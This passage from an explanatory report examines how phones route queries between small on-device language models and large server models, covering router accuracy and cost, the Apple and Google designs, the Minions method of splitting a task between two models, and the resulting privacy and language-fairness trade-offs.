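| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

A router with 80% accuracy saves almost exactly 80% of what a perfect router would (0.8 × 73.8 = 59.0). This follows from the assumption that misrouted queries go to the large model, so a routing mistake costs money but never lowers answer quality.

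Real routers sometimes send an easy query to the data centre, which wastes money but still gives the user a good answer. They also sometimes keep a hard query on the device, and the user gets a bad answer. The software can then fall back to the large model only if it detects that the local answer is bad, which is the problem the router is supposed to solve.

Suppose instead that the router is right 80 percent of the time on both easy and hard queries. It would keep a fifth of the hard queries on the device, which is 3.9 percent of all queries, or about 3.1 million bad answers a day. A router that never escalated anything would have nearly the same overall accuracy, 80.7 percent, but every hard query would get a bad answer, so overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a router.

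Saad-Falcon and colleagues call 80 percent a realistic target and credit RouteLLM with 70 to 85 percent on real workloads. RouteLLM's main results use other measures, such as the share of the quality gap that a router closes, so they don't directly support the 70 to 85 percent figure. The 59 percent saving is best read as what a router could save if something else caught all its harmful mistakes.

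### How Apple and Google divide the work

Apple seems to divide work mainly by feature. Dictation and Siri's new voices use the on-device model AFM 3 Core Advanced, while image generation runs on a server. For text, AFM 3 Cloud is the general server model, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles complex reasoning and tasks that require tools. Cloud Pro is the one model of the five that runs on Nvidia chips in Google's servers (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s third-generation Foundation Models explained*), and Apple says it has the same privacy protections as the others.

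Developers can decide in advance where a feature such as image editing should run, so the device doesn't need a confidence test for it. But an open question to Siri could be easy or hard, so dividing work by feature doesn't settle where to send it. Apple's announcement gives no rule for such requests and doesn't mention telling the user when one leaves the phone. In the earlier iOS 18, Siri asked before passing a question to ChatGPT, and owners could export a log of the requests their phone had sent to Apple's servers.

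Google has a similar arrangement for its Pixel phones. The small model Gemini Nano runs on the phone, and Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, runs larger Gemini models on Google's servers. Google says even it can't access the data. The first uses were also specific features, such as summaries of recordings in more languages. Google's launch announcement didn't describe a test of the phone model's confidence either.

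The benefit of escalation also depends on how good the larger model is. In the review *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) praises Siri's access to personal information and apps but finds its models worse than the competition's, and can't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple knowledge queries. A question that an iPhone sends to Apple's servers may therefore not reach a frontier model.

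### Sharing one task between two models

The device and the data centre can also work on the same request together. In *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), a small model reads a long document on the user's computer, and a large hosted model directs the work without seeing the full text:

1. The large model receives the question and writes a short program that splits the document into pieces and gives each piece a simple job, such as finding the total revenue for 2015.
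2. The small model does the jobs on the user's computer and discards the ones for which it found nothing.
3. The large model combines the remaining results, then either answers the question or starts another round.

Narayan and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o to answer questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. Llama alone answered 44.4 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o alone answered 72.4 percent. Together they reached 70.9 percent, which is 97.9 percent of GPT-4o's score, while the cost of using GPT-4o fell from 23.3 to 4.2 cents per question. A simpler version, in which the two models only exchanged messages, cost less than a cent per question. It scored only 63.0 percent because the small model had trouble with long texts and multi-part instructions.

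These costs leave out the user's hardware and electricity. The researchers also calculated that the method could take up to five times as long as using the large model alone in some conditions. It would be slower still on a phone. Judging by GPT-4o's price, the financial reports are about 100,000 tokens long. At the speed of LFM2.5-2.6B on an iPhone 17 Pro, processing one report once would take about 13 minutes.

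In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently, for devices as small as a smartwatch. A model on the device, with only 8 to 30 million parameters, writes the first four to eight words of a reply. A hosted model then continues the sentence and corrects the opening if necessary. The reply seems to start at once, but every request still needs a connection.

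### Privacy, offline use and unfamiliar requests

Escalation sends the question off the device and requires a connection, so it gives up two of the main reasons for running a model locally. In a conversation, as *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) explains, context builds up on whichever side answers, so a follow-up sent to the data centre may need to take the earlier messages with it. Someone who asks a local model about a medical letter might later find that one difficult follow-up sent the whole letter to a server.

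Software can limit how much data it sends to the larger model. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) proposes deciding at each step of a task whether to proceed locally, check or retry locally, or escalate, and sending only the context the step needs. Minions also sends extracts instead of the full document. But an extract can contain the most sensitive line in a medical record, and Narayan and colleagues say they don't address privacy. Apple and Google instead rely on protecting the data on their servers, so users have to trust the companies' designs.

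How often a device passes questions to a larger model also determines how much privacy the user keeps. *SWARM-LLM* (2026) describes a prototype in which three small local models called a hosted model for about a quarter of the questions. The researchers chose the mix of easy and hard questions, so the share could be quite different for a real user.

A confidence test is useful even without a connection, because the phone can decline to answer questions it would otherwise pass to a larger model. In the example of 100 questions, an offline phone would answer 70 with 93 percent accuracy and decline 30. It would withhold 10 right answers but give only 5 wrong ones instead of 25. A user who doesn't want any text to leave the phone could choose the same setting.

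Routers have more trouble with kinds of questions they weren't trained on. RouteLLM's routers, trained on people's votes on chatbot answers, did no better than choosing a model at random on MMLU's exam questions until Ong and colleagues added about 1,500 similar questions to the training data. Even then, the best router had to send 35 percent of the questions to GPT-4 to close half the accuracy gap between it and the smaller model, compared with 50 percent for random choice. The routers still worked when the researchers replaced both models with new ones. A phone maker could therefore update the models without retraining the router, but would have to keep collecting examples of what people ask.

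Language can cause the same kind of failure. When Hossen and colleagues applied one confidence threshold to four languages, the share of questions escalated differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Speakers of some languages would get far more help from the larger model than others asking the same questions. Escalating an equal share in each language removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy.

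The most serious objection to relying on a confidence threshold is that small models are often confident when they are wrong, and the threshold can't catch those errors. Training a model to decline more often helps, as it did with Liquid AI's phone models. Developers can also write fixed rules for the riskiest subjects. For example, a phone can always open the official election page for a question about a voting deadline, regardless of how confident its model is.
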